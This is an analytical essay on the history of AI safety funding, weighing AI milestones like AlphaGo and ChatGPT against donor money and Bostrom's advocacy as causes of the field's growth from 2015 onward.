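AlphaGo alone can't explain FLI's grants, OpenAI or the Leverhulme Centre, because the important decisions about all three came before DeepMind announced it. The series of results since 2012 fits all the dates. It also fits the written evidence, because Karnofsky, Russell and *Concrete Problems* all either mentioned Go alongside other advances or responded to earlier ones. Even during the Seoul match, Anders Sandberg of FHI told AFP that events like it were the peaks of waves and that people should watch "the underlying flood".

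But this broader explanation is difficult to refute. Researchers announced a notable result in most years after 2012, so any decision to found an institution came soon after one. The results don't explain why the growth began in 2015 rather than 2013. Perhaps people needed to see several successes before they took the trend seriously, or the results had little effect until Bostrom published his book and Musk provided money.

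The private-knowledge explanation fits DeepMind best, since its staff knew about the win over Fan Hui three months before the public did. If the win had frightened them, though, it is odd that the safety group formed only about a year later, even allowing for the time needed for hiring. Musk had also invested in DeepMind, but no longer held shares when he made his large gifts.

Karnofsky is an intermediate case. His estimate relied on many undocumented conversations, and by June 2016 Amodei and Olah both worked at Google Brain. But every example of progress he gave was public. His advisers seem to have given him an expert interpretation of published results rather than news of secret ones. This could explain why he reacted to deep learning earlier and more strongly than other philanthropists with access to the same papers.

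### Were these the real reasons?

Someone who has already decided to support AI safety has good reason to mention AI's latest success, because it makes the decision look timely. Mentioning a success therefore doesn't by itself show that it prompted the decision. Russell may have brought up AlphaGo because he was talking to a reporter who was covering the match, and *Concrete Problems* may mention Go because machine learning papers often begin with a list of recent successes. MIRI acknowledged that it had been changing direction before its staff revised their timelines.

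Karnofsky's account is more credible. He said that his decision to give AI such a high priority depended on his timeline, but his decision to work on it at all did not. He also described findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems. His views on timelines had changed before he committed the extra staff. Two months after AlphaGo's famous victory, he questioned whether it was surprising, which he would hardly have done if he had only wanted a dramatic justification. His examples also left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because these had impressed the public more than they had impressed researchers.

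Karnofsky's reasons, even if sincere, may have depended on whom he consulted. His three main advisers were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he worried that their influence and the movement's might have created an "echo chamber". More sceptical advisers might have identified many more unsolved problems from the same results. He discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers and saw few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short.

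Other wealthy donors could read about the same advances in image recognition and video-game playing, but Karnofsky knew of none except Musk who had responded on a similar scale.

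## Separating the causes within 2015 and 2016

Musk and Karnofsky could each have been responding to Bostrom's argument, to several years of progress in AI, or to both. Neither man can know for certain what he would have done if AI had not advanced, so even an honest account of his reasons would not fully settle the question. Dates, budgets for unrelated causes and the backgrounds of the people who entered the field are less direct evidence, but they depend less on memory.

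### Dating the growth by decision

AlphaGo could only have caused decisions that people made after they heard about it, which for almost everyone outside DeepMind means on or after 27 January 2016.

FLI's grants show how much it matters to date funding by when it was awarded rather than when it was spent. By 1 July 2015, FLI had chosen 37 teams and planned to give them about $7m, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar assumed that the winners spent 37% of their awards in 2016, or about $2.6m. Spending across the field rose by $3.28m that year, so FLI's grants seem to account for 79% of the growth in the year of the Seoul match, even though FLI had picked the winners nearly seven months before DeepMind announced any result.

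The true share is probably lower. FLI's list of individual awards adds up to $6.7m, which would reduce the share to 76%, and its later total of $6.5m would reduce it to 73%. The larger problem is that the $1.5m award to Bostrom's policy centre may have been counted twice. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced about £1m for FHI and CSER on the same day as FLI's other awards. Farquhar lists the centre under FHI to avoid counting its money twice, but concedes that some money may appear twice anyway, because so many organisations were passing on other donors' grants. Farquhar also thought that the centre had begun spending in 2015, and the money it spent that year can't explain growth in 2016.

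Adding up Farquhar's estimates project by project avoids most of this difficulty.

| Source of the growth in 2016 | Increase | Share | When somebody decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's grants, including the Oxford centre | $2.16m | 66% | By July 2015 |
| Safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI | $0.90m | 28% | Unclear, but probably 2016 for many |
| MIRI, FHI's other work, new centres and outreach | $0.20m | 6% | Mixed |

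The rows add up to slightly less than $3.28m because of rounding. On these figures, AlphaGo could have caused at most about a third of the growth in 2016, nearly all of it inside companies. It can't have caused any of the $1.53m increase in 2015, except perhaps through people who heard about the Fan Hui match privately. Across both years, about 77% of the growth came from money that people had already spent or promised when DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

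The company figures are uncertain enough that these percentages could be off by several points. Farquhar allows $150,000 for safety research at OpenAI in 2015, half the annual cost of a researcher, although OpenAI announced its plans only three weeks before the end of the year. The 37% is also an average across all of FLI's grants, and Farquhar assumes that the winners spent nothing in 2015. Most projects were due to start by that September. If they started on time, some of the growth counted in 2016 happened in 2015, and AlphaGo could have caused even less of the total.

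FLI paid its three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, as Open Philanthropy learned from helping with the competition, so FLI could in principle have reconsidered them after AlphaGo. But most of the money that grantees spent in 2016 would have come from the first instalment. FLI had also settled on a round of about $6m when it invited proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

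Large gifts show a different pattern again when sorted by the year the donor decided to give. CSER (2015) announced Musk's $10m on 15 January 2015. Open Philanthropy's contribution to FLI brought that year's total to $11.2m, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy approved about $11m. Large commitments were therefore about the same in both years, and if the Leverhulme Trust's £10m counts as AI safety money, they declined in 2016, the year AlphaGo became famous. This comparison leaves out MIRI's ordinary donors, company budgets and OpenAI's $1bn pledge. It also counts all of Musk's gift as decided in early 2015, although FLI kept about $4m to spend later on the research areas that proved most promising.

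Dates can rule out AlphaGo as a cause of decisions made before it, but they can't rule out earlier deep-learning results. They are much less useful for decisions made after January 2016. For example, Open Philanthropy approved its grant to Russell's centre after the Seoul match, but it had already spent the previous two years looking into AI risk.

### What other causes received

Open Philanthropy was giving far more to all its causes in 2016. Its grants to causes unrelated to AI help show how much growth the couple's fortune and a larger staff would have produced without any AI-specific reason.

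In April 2016, Karnofsky set targets for three causes: criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. His later reviews (Karnofsky on 2016 and Karnofsky on 2017) give the sums Open Philanthropy then approved.

| Cause | Target for 2016 | Approved in 2016 | Approved in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | At least $10m | $21m | $15m |
| Criminal justice reform | At least $10m | $20m | $20m |
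| Farm animal welfare | At least $10m | $15m | $20m |
| AI risk | None | $11m | $40m |

AI was the smallest of the four in 2016. Its grants had grown quickly, from $1.2m in 2015, but farm animal welfare grants had grown from $2.5m to $15m in the same time. If AI grants had also risen sixfold, they would have reached about $7m, which leaves about $4m of growth specific to AI. But if they had risen by the same number of dollars as farm animal grants, they would have reached almost $14m, more than they actually did. The figures don't show which comparison is right. Growth rates are unreliable when a programme starts from a single grant, as the AI programme did.

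The result is clearer in 2017. The three other causes together received $56m in 2016 and $55m in 2017, while AI grants rose by $29m. This increase is not strong evidence of something specific to AI, because it came from a single $30m grant to OpenAI. The remaining AI grants came to about $10m, slightly less than in 2016. Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant a year after the Seoul match and justified it partly by the chance that powerful AI would arrive early.

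However, staff time may be a better comparison than money. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote on Open Philanthropy's blog that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that his group was committing more of it to AI than to any other cause. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare each had a specialist, and one senior colleague spent part of his time supporting them. Dewey worked on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead each spent part of their time on it. Growth in the couple's giving would explain why every cause got more money, but not why AI got so much senior staff time.

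Karnofsky had expected this choice to set back the group's other work significantly, but at the end of the year he reported that it hadn't forced the group to cut or suspend any of its other top priorities. Open Philanthropy did spend the extra time, but it gave up less to do so than the April plan suggested. A smaller change of opinion might therefore have been enough to prompt the choice.

None of the three comparison causes is ideal. Biosecurity had its own shock, the Ebola outbreak, and $16m of its $21m in 2016 went to one organisation, the Center for Health Security. Farm animal campaigners were winning promises from large food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to expand that programme. If events also drove growth in the other causes, the comparison understates how unusual AI's growth was.

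Bostrom's book and AlphaGo both concerned AI, and neither gave anyone a reason to fund chicken welfare. So although an ideal comparison could isolate growth specific to AI, it couldn't show how much of that growth came from the book's argument and how much from the news about AlphaGo.

### Who entered the field

All five of the main new institutions had some earlier connection to the small circle around MIRI, FHI and effective altruism. If news about AI was enough to make people act, many of the new institutions should have come from outside that circle.

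| Institution | Earlier connection |
|---|---|
| FLI's grant programme | Tallinn, an FLI founder, had been giving to MIRI for years |
| OpenAI | Musk had funded FLI, and Thiel had funded MIRI |
| Leverhulme Centre | Price, its leader, attended the Puerto Rico conference |
| Berkeley centre | Russell had spoken at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013 |
| DeepMind's safety group | Early members came from FLI and FHI |

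The five-out-of-five result depends almost entirely on counting loose connections. By 2015 FLI had invited so many leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico that a prominent person with no connection would have been hard to find. Under a stricter standard, such as a founder who had held a research post at MIRI or FHI, hardly any of the five would qualify.

FLI's 37 awards are a larger sample. Eight went to people with ties to MIRI or FHI. Open Philanthropy counted eight that went to the effective altruism community, and two more to CFAR and its summer programme. These lists probably overlap, so between 10 and 18 of the winners were insiders. The other 19 to 27, at least half of the total, came from outside. An explanation based on alarm predicts outside winners, but their presence isn't evidence of alarm, because people can also enter a field for the funding. These winners applied in early 2015,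 before AlphaGo was publicly known, and the money was the obvious attraction.

The estimates also exclude some outsiders because their definition of AI safety leaves out near-term AI policy. Farquhar wrote in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into that area. He also noted that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27m centre, but had not yet said exactly what it would do. That is four times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. These newcomers arrived at about the time when AlphaGo could have influenced them. If it did, it increased interest in AI's effects on society in general, while the people who founded institutions to prevent a catastrophe were mostly those who already knew the argument for doing so.

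The researchers whom Karnofsky's team interviewed in the spring of 2016 fit this pattern. The team held 25 conversations over about two months, during or soon after the Seoul match. Roughly three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior company researchers, and the team sought out likely critics. Most of those who agreed to talk were broadly sympathetic, but most had spent little time thinking about the risks. Although they understood AlphaGo far better than the public did, it had apparently not yet led them to take up the subject.

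Philanthropists were also slow to respond. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an effective altruism audience that he had seen few other funders enter the field over the past year, though he had thought it quite possible that more would, given the growing attention to artificial general intelligence. He was looking for funders who shared his priorities, and may not have counted something like the MIT centre. Still, if news alone could turn wealthy people into AI safety donors, several should have appeared in the year after AlphaGo.

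At least one public body appears to have responded to FLI's open letter rather than to a Go match. Open Philanthropy understood that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. A statement signed by respected scientists was apparently enough to start the conversation, without the foundation needing Musk's money or a tie to effective altruism.

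### Shortages of money and people

Statements about shortages can show whether a lack of money or a lack of trained people was limiting AI safety at a given time, and which one's growth allowed the field to expand. Vacancies and rising pay are signs that a field has money but too few trained people, while turning good applicants away is a sign that it has people but too little money.

Money was the main shortage until 2015. FHI had turned away applicants it wanted to hire, and FLI could fund only about one in eight of the teams that applied. An extra million dollars could evidently fund research that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

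By 2016 people were less sure what more money would achieve. One article that year was titled *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*. "Room for more funding" is a term from charity evaluation for the largest sum an organisation could put to good use right away. In May, Karnofsky thought some groups focused on AI risk could still use substantially more money, though he saw few grants that were ready to make.

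A grant can relieve a shortage of money without immediately paying for much research, as FHI's experience shows. FHI's income came mostly from academic grants, which arrived irregularly. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that FHI would add £1m of a new grant to its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327m, and use the rest to hire junior staff. FHI was then spending about £1m a year, so the new reserves could have covered more than a year's costs. It evidently valued financial security more than hiring quickly.

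The shortage also differed between technical research and strategy. Dewey thought that university AI departments already contained people with the skills for technical safety research, so donors could help just by paying professors and students. He admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build a field of AI strategy. The field needed people who understood machine learning, international politics and the history of technology, and no academic discipline trained them.

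Farquhar's detailed estimates fit Dewey's account. Spending on technical research rose from $0.95m in 2014 to $4.66m in 2016, almost fivefold, while spending on strategy rose from $0.80m to $1.50m. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the detailed estimates imply about 60%, mostly because of the Oxford centre. Farquhar suggested that non-technical work had lagged because it was harder to say who should do it and how to train them. If money had been the only constraint, a donor could have expanded both kinds of work equally easily.

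New funding mainly drove the growth of 2015, at least in universities, where it reached researchers who already had usable skills. From 2016, a shortage of suitable people increasingly limited how fast the field could use its funding, especially in strategy and at the companies, where OpenAI was raising its pay offers to compete with DeepMind.

A reported shortage of staff doesn't show whether the money came from alarm about AI. Employers would report the same shortage whether donors funded more posts because they had sold a company or because AlphaGo had alarmed them.

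| What changed | Posts on offer | Candidates | Likely effect on pay | Shortage that people report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor becomes richer | More | Same | Up | People |
| AI news alarms a donor | More | Same | Up | People |
| A new programme trains researchers | Same | More | Down | Money |
| AI news alarms students | Same | More | Down | Money |

The causes in the first two rows have identical effects, and so do those in the last two. We can use pay and vacancies to distinguish new money from new people, but not to distinguish either from a reaction to news. To tell whether a donor gave more because they were richer or because they were more worried, we need evidence about that donor.

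### Tracing a decision through documents

Political scientists call the close study of such evidence process tracing. They take one decision and ask what traces each explanation would have left, rather than comparing many cases. One of them, Stephen Van Evera, named two of the tests they use. A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet, so failing it nearly eliminates the explanation, but passing it proves little. A smoking-gun test depends on evidence that would nearly settle the matter but is so unlikely to survive that its absence means little.

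One explanation for Musk's gift to FLI, for example, is that the agreement among AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him to give. This explanation fails if he had promised the money before the conference. A private message from December 2014 refusing FLI's request, followed by one from January saying the researchers had changed his mind, would strongly confirm it.

To see how differently the two tests work, suppose someone starts by giving the explanation a 40% chance of being right. All the percentages here are illustrative.

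| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief after finding it | Belief after learning it doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise before the conference | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |
| Private messages showing a change of mind | 20% | 1% | 93% | 35% |
| A public statement crediting the researchers | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. For the private messages, there is an 8% chance (40% × 20%) that the explanation is right and the messages turn up, and a 0.6% chance (60% × 1%) that it is wrong and they turn up anyway. Finding the messages would therefore raise the probability of the explanation from 40% to 8 ÷ 8.6, or 93%.

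When Musk announced the gift he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that this widespread agreement had moved him to fund the programme. His statement is evidence that researchers' acceptance of the ideas attracted money, but a donor who had decided months earlier might have said the same thing out of politeness. FLI had also organised the conference and the letter, so it had an interest in crediting them. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, which suggests that the researchers' agreement had more effect on his willingness to donate than on his opinion of the danger.

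Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016 is harder to trace. If AlphaGo led Karnofsky and Beckstead to commit extra time, they must have decided to do so after 27 January. The plan appeared on 29 April, after the Seoul match, but Open Philanthropy could have made the main decisions earlier. According to the dates on its list of posts, it had told readers on 23 February, before the match, that its annual review and plan would be late. The plan may have come out after the match only because of this delay.

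The explanation that AlphaGo changed Karnofsky's estimate of when powerful AI might arrive has a similar weakness. He had been looking into the question for about a year when he published the estimate in May 2016, although he could have settled on the final figure after hearing about AlphaGo.

Open Philanthropy was considering a full-time AI post, and had taken Dewey on for a trial, before AlphaGo was public, so the supply-side explanation passes its most obvious test. For Dewey's post, this timing is close to conclusive evidence. The same evidence doesn't extend to the two senior generalists, and committing their time was the unusual part of the decision.

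Drafts of the 2016 plan could show whether AlphaGo caused the decision to give AI extra time from Karnofsky and Beckstead. If a draft from early January already included that time, AlphaGo wasn't the cause. If the time first appeared in a draft from late March, with a comment about the match in Seoul, AlphaGo probably was the cause.

### When causes multiply each other

Looking for a single cause may be a mistake, because funding an AI safety institute takes both money and concern about AI. If each makes the other more effective, the field's output might be roughly its resources multiplied by the concern people feel. In that case, doubling both would roughly quadruple the output.

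| Resources | Concern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Output rises by 3 units. Extra resources alone would have added 1 unit, and so would extra concern alone. The third unit appears only when both grow, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

This can make two people with the same facts seem to disagree. Without the extra resources, output would have been 2 instead of 4, so one person can truthfully say that two thirds of the growth depended on money. The other can say the same about concern. The two shares add up to more than the whole growth because both include the shared unit.

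The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total by treating the changes as happening one after the other. If resources double first, they add 1 unit and concern then adds 2. If concern doubles first, it adds 1 unit and resources then add 2. The Shapley value of each cause is its average contribution over both orders, which is 1.5 units. This rule shares credit fairly, but it doesn't show what actually happened.

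Multiplication may understate how much the two causes depended on each other. FHI turned away people who wanted to work on the problem when it had no money to pay them, and Moskovitz and Tuna had billions of dollars for years before they gave anything to AI safety. In both cases, one cause without the other produced almost nothing. In the extreme case, output equals whichever of the two is scarcer. Doubling either one alone then adds nothing, and doubling both adds 1 unit, all of it due to the two together.

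The split also depends on how much each cause grew, and nobody measured concern. The field's spending rose to 3.75 times its 2014 level by 2016. The multiplication model gives the same increase if resources tripled and concern rose by a quarter. Under Shapley's method, resources then account for 82% of the increase and concern for 18%. If both grew by the same factor, about 1.94, each accounts for half.

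News about AI would account for only part of the growth attributed to concern, since some people became concerned because of Bostrom's book or the Puerto Rico conference. If half of the new concern came from news, news would account for roughly 9% of the growth in the first example and 25% in the second. AlphaGo would account for even less, because about three quarters of the growth came from decisions people made before DeepMind announced it.

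## Comparisons with other periods, from Deep Blue to the FTX collapse

Money, arguments and AI results all arrived together in 2015 and 2016, so data from those two years aren't enough to fully separate their effects. In other years, one arrived without the others. A famous AI result at a time when nobody had money for AI safety gives a rough idea of the effect of news alone, and an institute that opened in a quiet period for AI does the same for resources.

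### Famous results without money

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 in a match covered by the world's press, but *Timeline of AI safety* has no entry for it. The first safety organisation on that timeline is MIRI, which opened more than three years later. Yudkowsky was already writing about superhuman machines before the match. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he traced the essay to a sentence he had read, which predicted that history would pass beyond human understanding, and he remembered thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

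IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in a televised match in February 2011. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was founded the same year and CSER the next, but both study many dangers besides AI. FHI was also turning to AI around this time, but it held its first AI conference in January 2011, a month before the broadcast.

In the autumn of 2012, a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The result convinced many computer scientists that deep learning worked. Yet two years later, as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports, MIRI and FHI were still doing almost all AI safety work. CSER had opened but was still looking for money to start its research.

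The years after ImageNet are more informative than the years after Deep Blue because there is evidence of a shortage of funding. At about the time of the ImageNet contest, FHI was turning away able applicants because it couldn't afford to hire them. No similar evidence is known from 1997, when there was no institute to apply to.

### Were the early results too narrow?

Someone who thinks AI news drove the growth of 2015 and 2016 could reasonably reply that a result should alarm people only if they hear about it and believe its methods will work on other problems. The early results each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

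| Result | Public attention | Use of the methods beyond the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Very high | Very limited |
| Watson, 2011 | High, mainly in America | Limited |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Low | Very wide |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Very high | Fairly wide |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Very high | Very wide |

Deep Blue used chips designed for chess and examined enormous numbers of positions. It could do nothing else, so people could be amazed by it without expecting computers to write essays or run factories any sooner. The lack of new institutions after 1997 may therefore mean that nobody was alarmed, rather than that alarmed people had no money. The same goes for Watson, which Karnofsky left out of his examples of progress.

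The reply works less well for ImageNet, because researchers understood the result and some were senior enough to start a centre. If evidence about AI's abilities were enough to produce safety institutions, a few should have appeared in computer science departments in 2013.

The reply also creates a problem for the demand-side explanation of 2015. If a result has to be both famous and general to alarm people, the first such result in the table is AlphaGo. But FLI had awarded its grants, and OpenAI's founders and the Leverhulme Trust had made their plans, before the public knew about AlphaGo. AI news can explain those decisions only if less famous results also move people to act, which makes it harder to explain why so little happened in 2013.

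The evidence may well have built up gradually, and people may well have needed several years to absorb it. But a gradual change in opinion is weaker evidence for the influence of AI results than a sudden response would be, because Bostrom's book and years of advocacy could also have caused it.

### Institutes that opened in quiet years

MIRI and FHI both opened when there was little exciting news about AI. MIRI's founders had ideas but very little money. In January 2000, seven months before the institute opened, Yudkowsky published a plan for bringing about superhuman AI. The institute didn't begin accepting donations until April 2001.

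MIRI's later growth depended on finding donors. Thiel offered to match donations in the winter of 2005–2006, and Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. Timelines also reports that several of MIRI's larger donors first learned of MIRI through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. A popular story can bring in donors in any year, regardless of what AI researchers are doing.

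It is debatable whether MIRI was an AI safety institution in 2000, since its mission was to create a friendly AI. Yudkowsky recalled in 1998 that he had once been sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical. He didn't realise until sometime between 2000 and 2003 that they wouldn't necessarily follow human morality. MIRI's official mission first included the word "safe" in 2007. Its founding is therefore stronger evidence that a few enthusiasts could start an AI institute without news to prompt them than that they could start a safety institute that way.

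FHI owed its start to a gift from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford more than £70m, then the largest donation in its history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom heard from fellow philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin wanted to pay for research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. According to Sandberg, FHI received £1.3m of Martin's money between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the total gift.

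FHI spent its first years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and its later turn to AI has two explanations. Ough connects the turn with the end in the early 2010s of an "AI winter", a period of slow progress and low interest. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and that its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. Sandberg worked at FHI at the time, and 2009 was before both Watson and the ImageNet result, so his account better explains how the change began. Progress in AI may have encouraged the institute to go further.

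A few committed people and a modest sum were evidently enough to start an institute without help from the news, but not enough to make it grow. In 2014, when MIRI was fourteen years old and FHI was nine, the two together spent only $1.75m.

### November 2022

The most informative comparison comes from a month in which money for AI safety suddenly disappeared and public concern about AI suddenly rose.

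Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. Its launch announcement listed Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI and Open Philanthropy, as chief executive and MacAskill as a member of the team. An open call for proposals drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, across all the causes the fund supported. McAleese (2023) estimated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* that the fund had given about $32m to AI safety by August. That was nearly five times what the whole field had spent in 2016. The money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, and the grants came before ChatGPT, so they are a fairly clear case of supply-driven growth.

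FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within months AI risk was a regular subject in the news and in parliaments.

The field lost much more than $32m a year. Alexander Berger, who became the sole head of Open Philanthropy in 2023, admits that his organisation had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), he calculates that the collapse cut expected future funding for work on global catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped.

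What happened to AI safety in 2023 differed between philanthropists, the people working in the field, and governments. The field should have contracted that year if its growth depended only on money, and boomed if it depended only on alarm.

### Grants after ChatGPT

McAleese updated the funding estimates in January 2025, which makes it possible to compare the three main philanthropic funders over the two years after ChatGPT's release.

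| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46m | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn's money) | $30m | $13.2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3m | $4.0m |
| Total | $80.3m | $80.8m |

The true totals are slightly lower, because Open Philanthropy supplied part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Still, these funders gave almost the same amount in both years, and the Future Fund gave nothing in either. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from late 2023, cites a projection by McAleese that the main funders would give 30% less that year than in 2022. It describes the exact figure as doubtful but a fall as likely. The greatest surge of public interest in AI up to that point therefore didn't lead established philanthropists to give more overall, at least not quickly.

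This doesn't prove that the alarm had no effect on them. The loss of money and the rise in concern came in the same month, so the totals show only their combined effect. Giving could have stayed steady because both effects were small or because two large effects cancelled out.

Berger's explanation of Open Philanthropy's decisions helps a little. After seeing AI's recent progress, he expected it to have more dramatic effects, so he thought avoiding bad outcomes was more important. Some of his colleagues were less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. Berger also thought ChatGPT had made policy work much more tractable. His change of mind is direct evidence that demand-side factors influenced the head of the largest funder.

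But the FTX collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. When it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of total spending, so if the total halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. A funder that follows this rule will partly replace a donor who disappears. This makes the field less sensitive to the loss of any one fortune, so the modest fall in grants understates how much the field depended on having rich donors at all.

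Open Philanthropy nevertheless reacted slowly. It lifted a pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks early in 2023, but Berger wrote the following March that such grants had not "increased much yet". One reason was a shortage of staff. Its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of people working on them had only doubled. According to *Observations on the funding landscape*, Ajeya Cotra was the only employee whose main job was making grants for technical AI safety.

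For several years, smaller funders had complained of too few good projects, but by the middle of 2023 they had more than they could afford. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications, and the Long-Term Future Fund expected to fall short by $450,000 a month. A shortage like this would be expected after the loss of a big donor, but also after a burst of interest among job-seekers, so we can't tell from the shortage which had the greater effect.

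The same survey did count five new grant-makers since the beginning of 2023, four of which were committing between $8.5m and $9.7m that year. It was unclear how much of this money was additional. Lightspeed's main funder, for example, was Tallinn, who had been supporting AI safety for more than a decade.

Some of the replacement money came from government and AI companies. In 2024 America's National Science Foundation gave $10m, OpenAI gave $9.9m, and a fund set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $3m. Together these sums equalled about 70% of what the Future Fund gave in 2022. This money wasn't wholly independent of the old philanthropic donors, since Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the $20m that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years.

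### Staff and governments after ChatGPT

The number of people in the field kept growing despite FTX's collapse. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts organisations, estimates the full-time staff at each one from its website and publications, and compares the result with an estimate from 2022.

| Type of work | Staff in 2022 | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
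| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |

A model from 2022 predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, and the later count was 604, or 25% more. ChatGPT may have drawn in some of the extra 120, but part of the difference comes from better searching, since the later count also covers more organisations. Most of the growth in technical research would apparently have happened if the earlier trend had continued.

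After 2022 the policy staff grew fivefold while the technical staff doubled. The pattern in 2015 and 2016 was the reverse, with spending on technical research rising almost fivefold and spending on strategy and policy less than doubling. Public alarm seems to create posts mainly for people who advise governments. If AlphaGo had affected the field as ChatGPT did, policy work should have grown faster in 2016 than it did. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone was trained for policy posts in 2016.

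Governments reacted fastest of all. On 24 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, the British government announced £100m (about $125m) for a taskforce on the large AI models behind such products. This was nearly four times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety, although it wasn't clear over how many years the government would spend it. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, and the United States and Japan set up their own institutes. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Bletchley Park in November.

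The demand-side explanation is strongest here. No government founded an AI safety institute in the decade after ImageNet, but several did soon after their voters began using a chatbot. AlphaGo had no comparable effect. *Timeline of AI safety* mentions that the Obama administration tried to understand the subject in 2016 but lists no government institute until 2023.

Even so, the governments had existing work to draw on. Berger reports that groups funded by Open Philanthropy contributed to the British summit and to an American executive order on AI, and argues that policymakers would have been slower to act without them. He was defending his own organisation's record, and ministers could have asked company engineers or university professors instead. But his claim fits Kingdon's theory that a crisis helps those who already have a proposal, and nobody had one in 1997.

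ChatGPT's small effect on philanthropic grants also makes it less likely that AlphaGo, a smaller shock, greatly increased them within a few months. But donors were losing money in 2022, whereas in 2016 Good Ventures had more than its advisers could spend. A donor whose assets have just halved may not respond as quickly as an equally worried donor with idle money.

### Fortunes that depend on AI

By 2026, resources had become much harder to separate from advances in AI. That year, Fortune reported that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dario and Daniela Amodei had started the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Dario Amodei had earlier advised Karnofsky.

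For every $1bn of shares the founders own, the pledge covers $800m, about seven times the $111m that, by McAleese's estimate, AI safety received from all the main funders in 2024. The pledges don't commit the founders to AI safety, and in the years after 2015 OpenAI's donors gave far less than had been announced. But if even a small part of the money goes to AI safety, that part could exceed everything earlier donors gave.

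The money pledged by Anthropic's founders exists because AI advanced. A setback at the company would reduce the value of their shares, and with it the amount they have promised to give. Moskovitz's fortune came from a social network and Bankman-Fried's from cryptocurrency, so a setback in AI research would have left both men about as rich as before. An impressive new model could make Anthropic's founders both richer and more worried about AI. If they then gave more, it would be impossible to tell from the timing alone whether they did so because they had more money or because they were more worried.

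There were earlier signs of this overlap. Some investors backed both DeepMind and AI safety. At FTX, Bankman-Fried's team led a large investment in Anthropic in 2022, the same year the Future Fund was paying for safety research.

Comparing gifts to different causes could still help separate the effect of wealth from the effect of worry about AI. If Anthropic's founders also give to a cause such as malaria prevention, greater wealth should raise their giving to both that cause and AI safety, while greater worry about AI should raise only their AI safety giving. The method would be less reliable than it was for Open Philanthropy in 2016, because powerful AI might also change what the founders think is worth doing about malaria.

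The growth of AI safety also helped create some of this wealth. Safety funding supported the careers of several people who later built leading AI companies, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30m while Amodei worked there. Safety funding, AI progress and concern about AI can now each increase the other two.

### Few cases and uneven records

The comparison rests on only about half a dozen cases, which differ in much more than the presence of money or news. Between Deep Blue and ChatGPT, the internet made it easier to find like-minded people, the effective altruism movement formed and grew, and technology companies became some of the richest in the world. Any of these changes could help explain why ChatGPT had more effect than Deep Blue.

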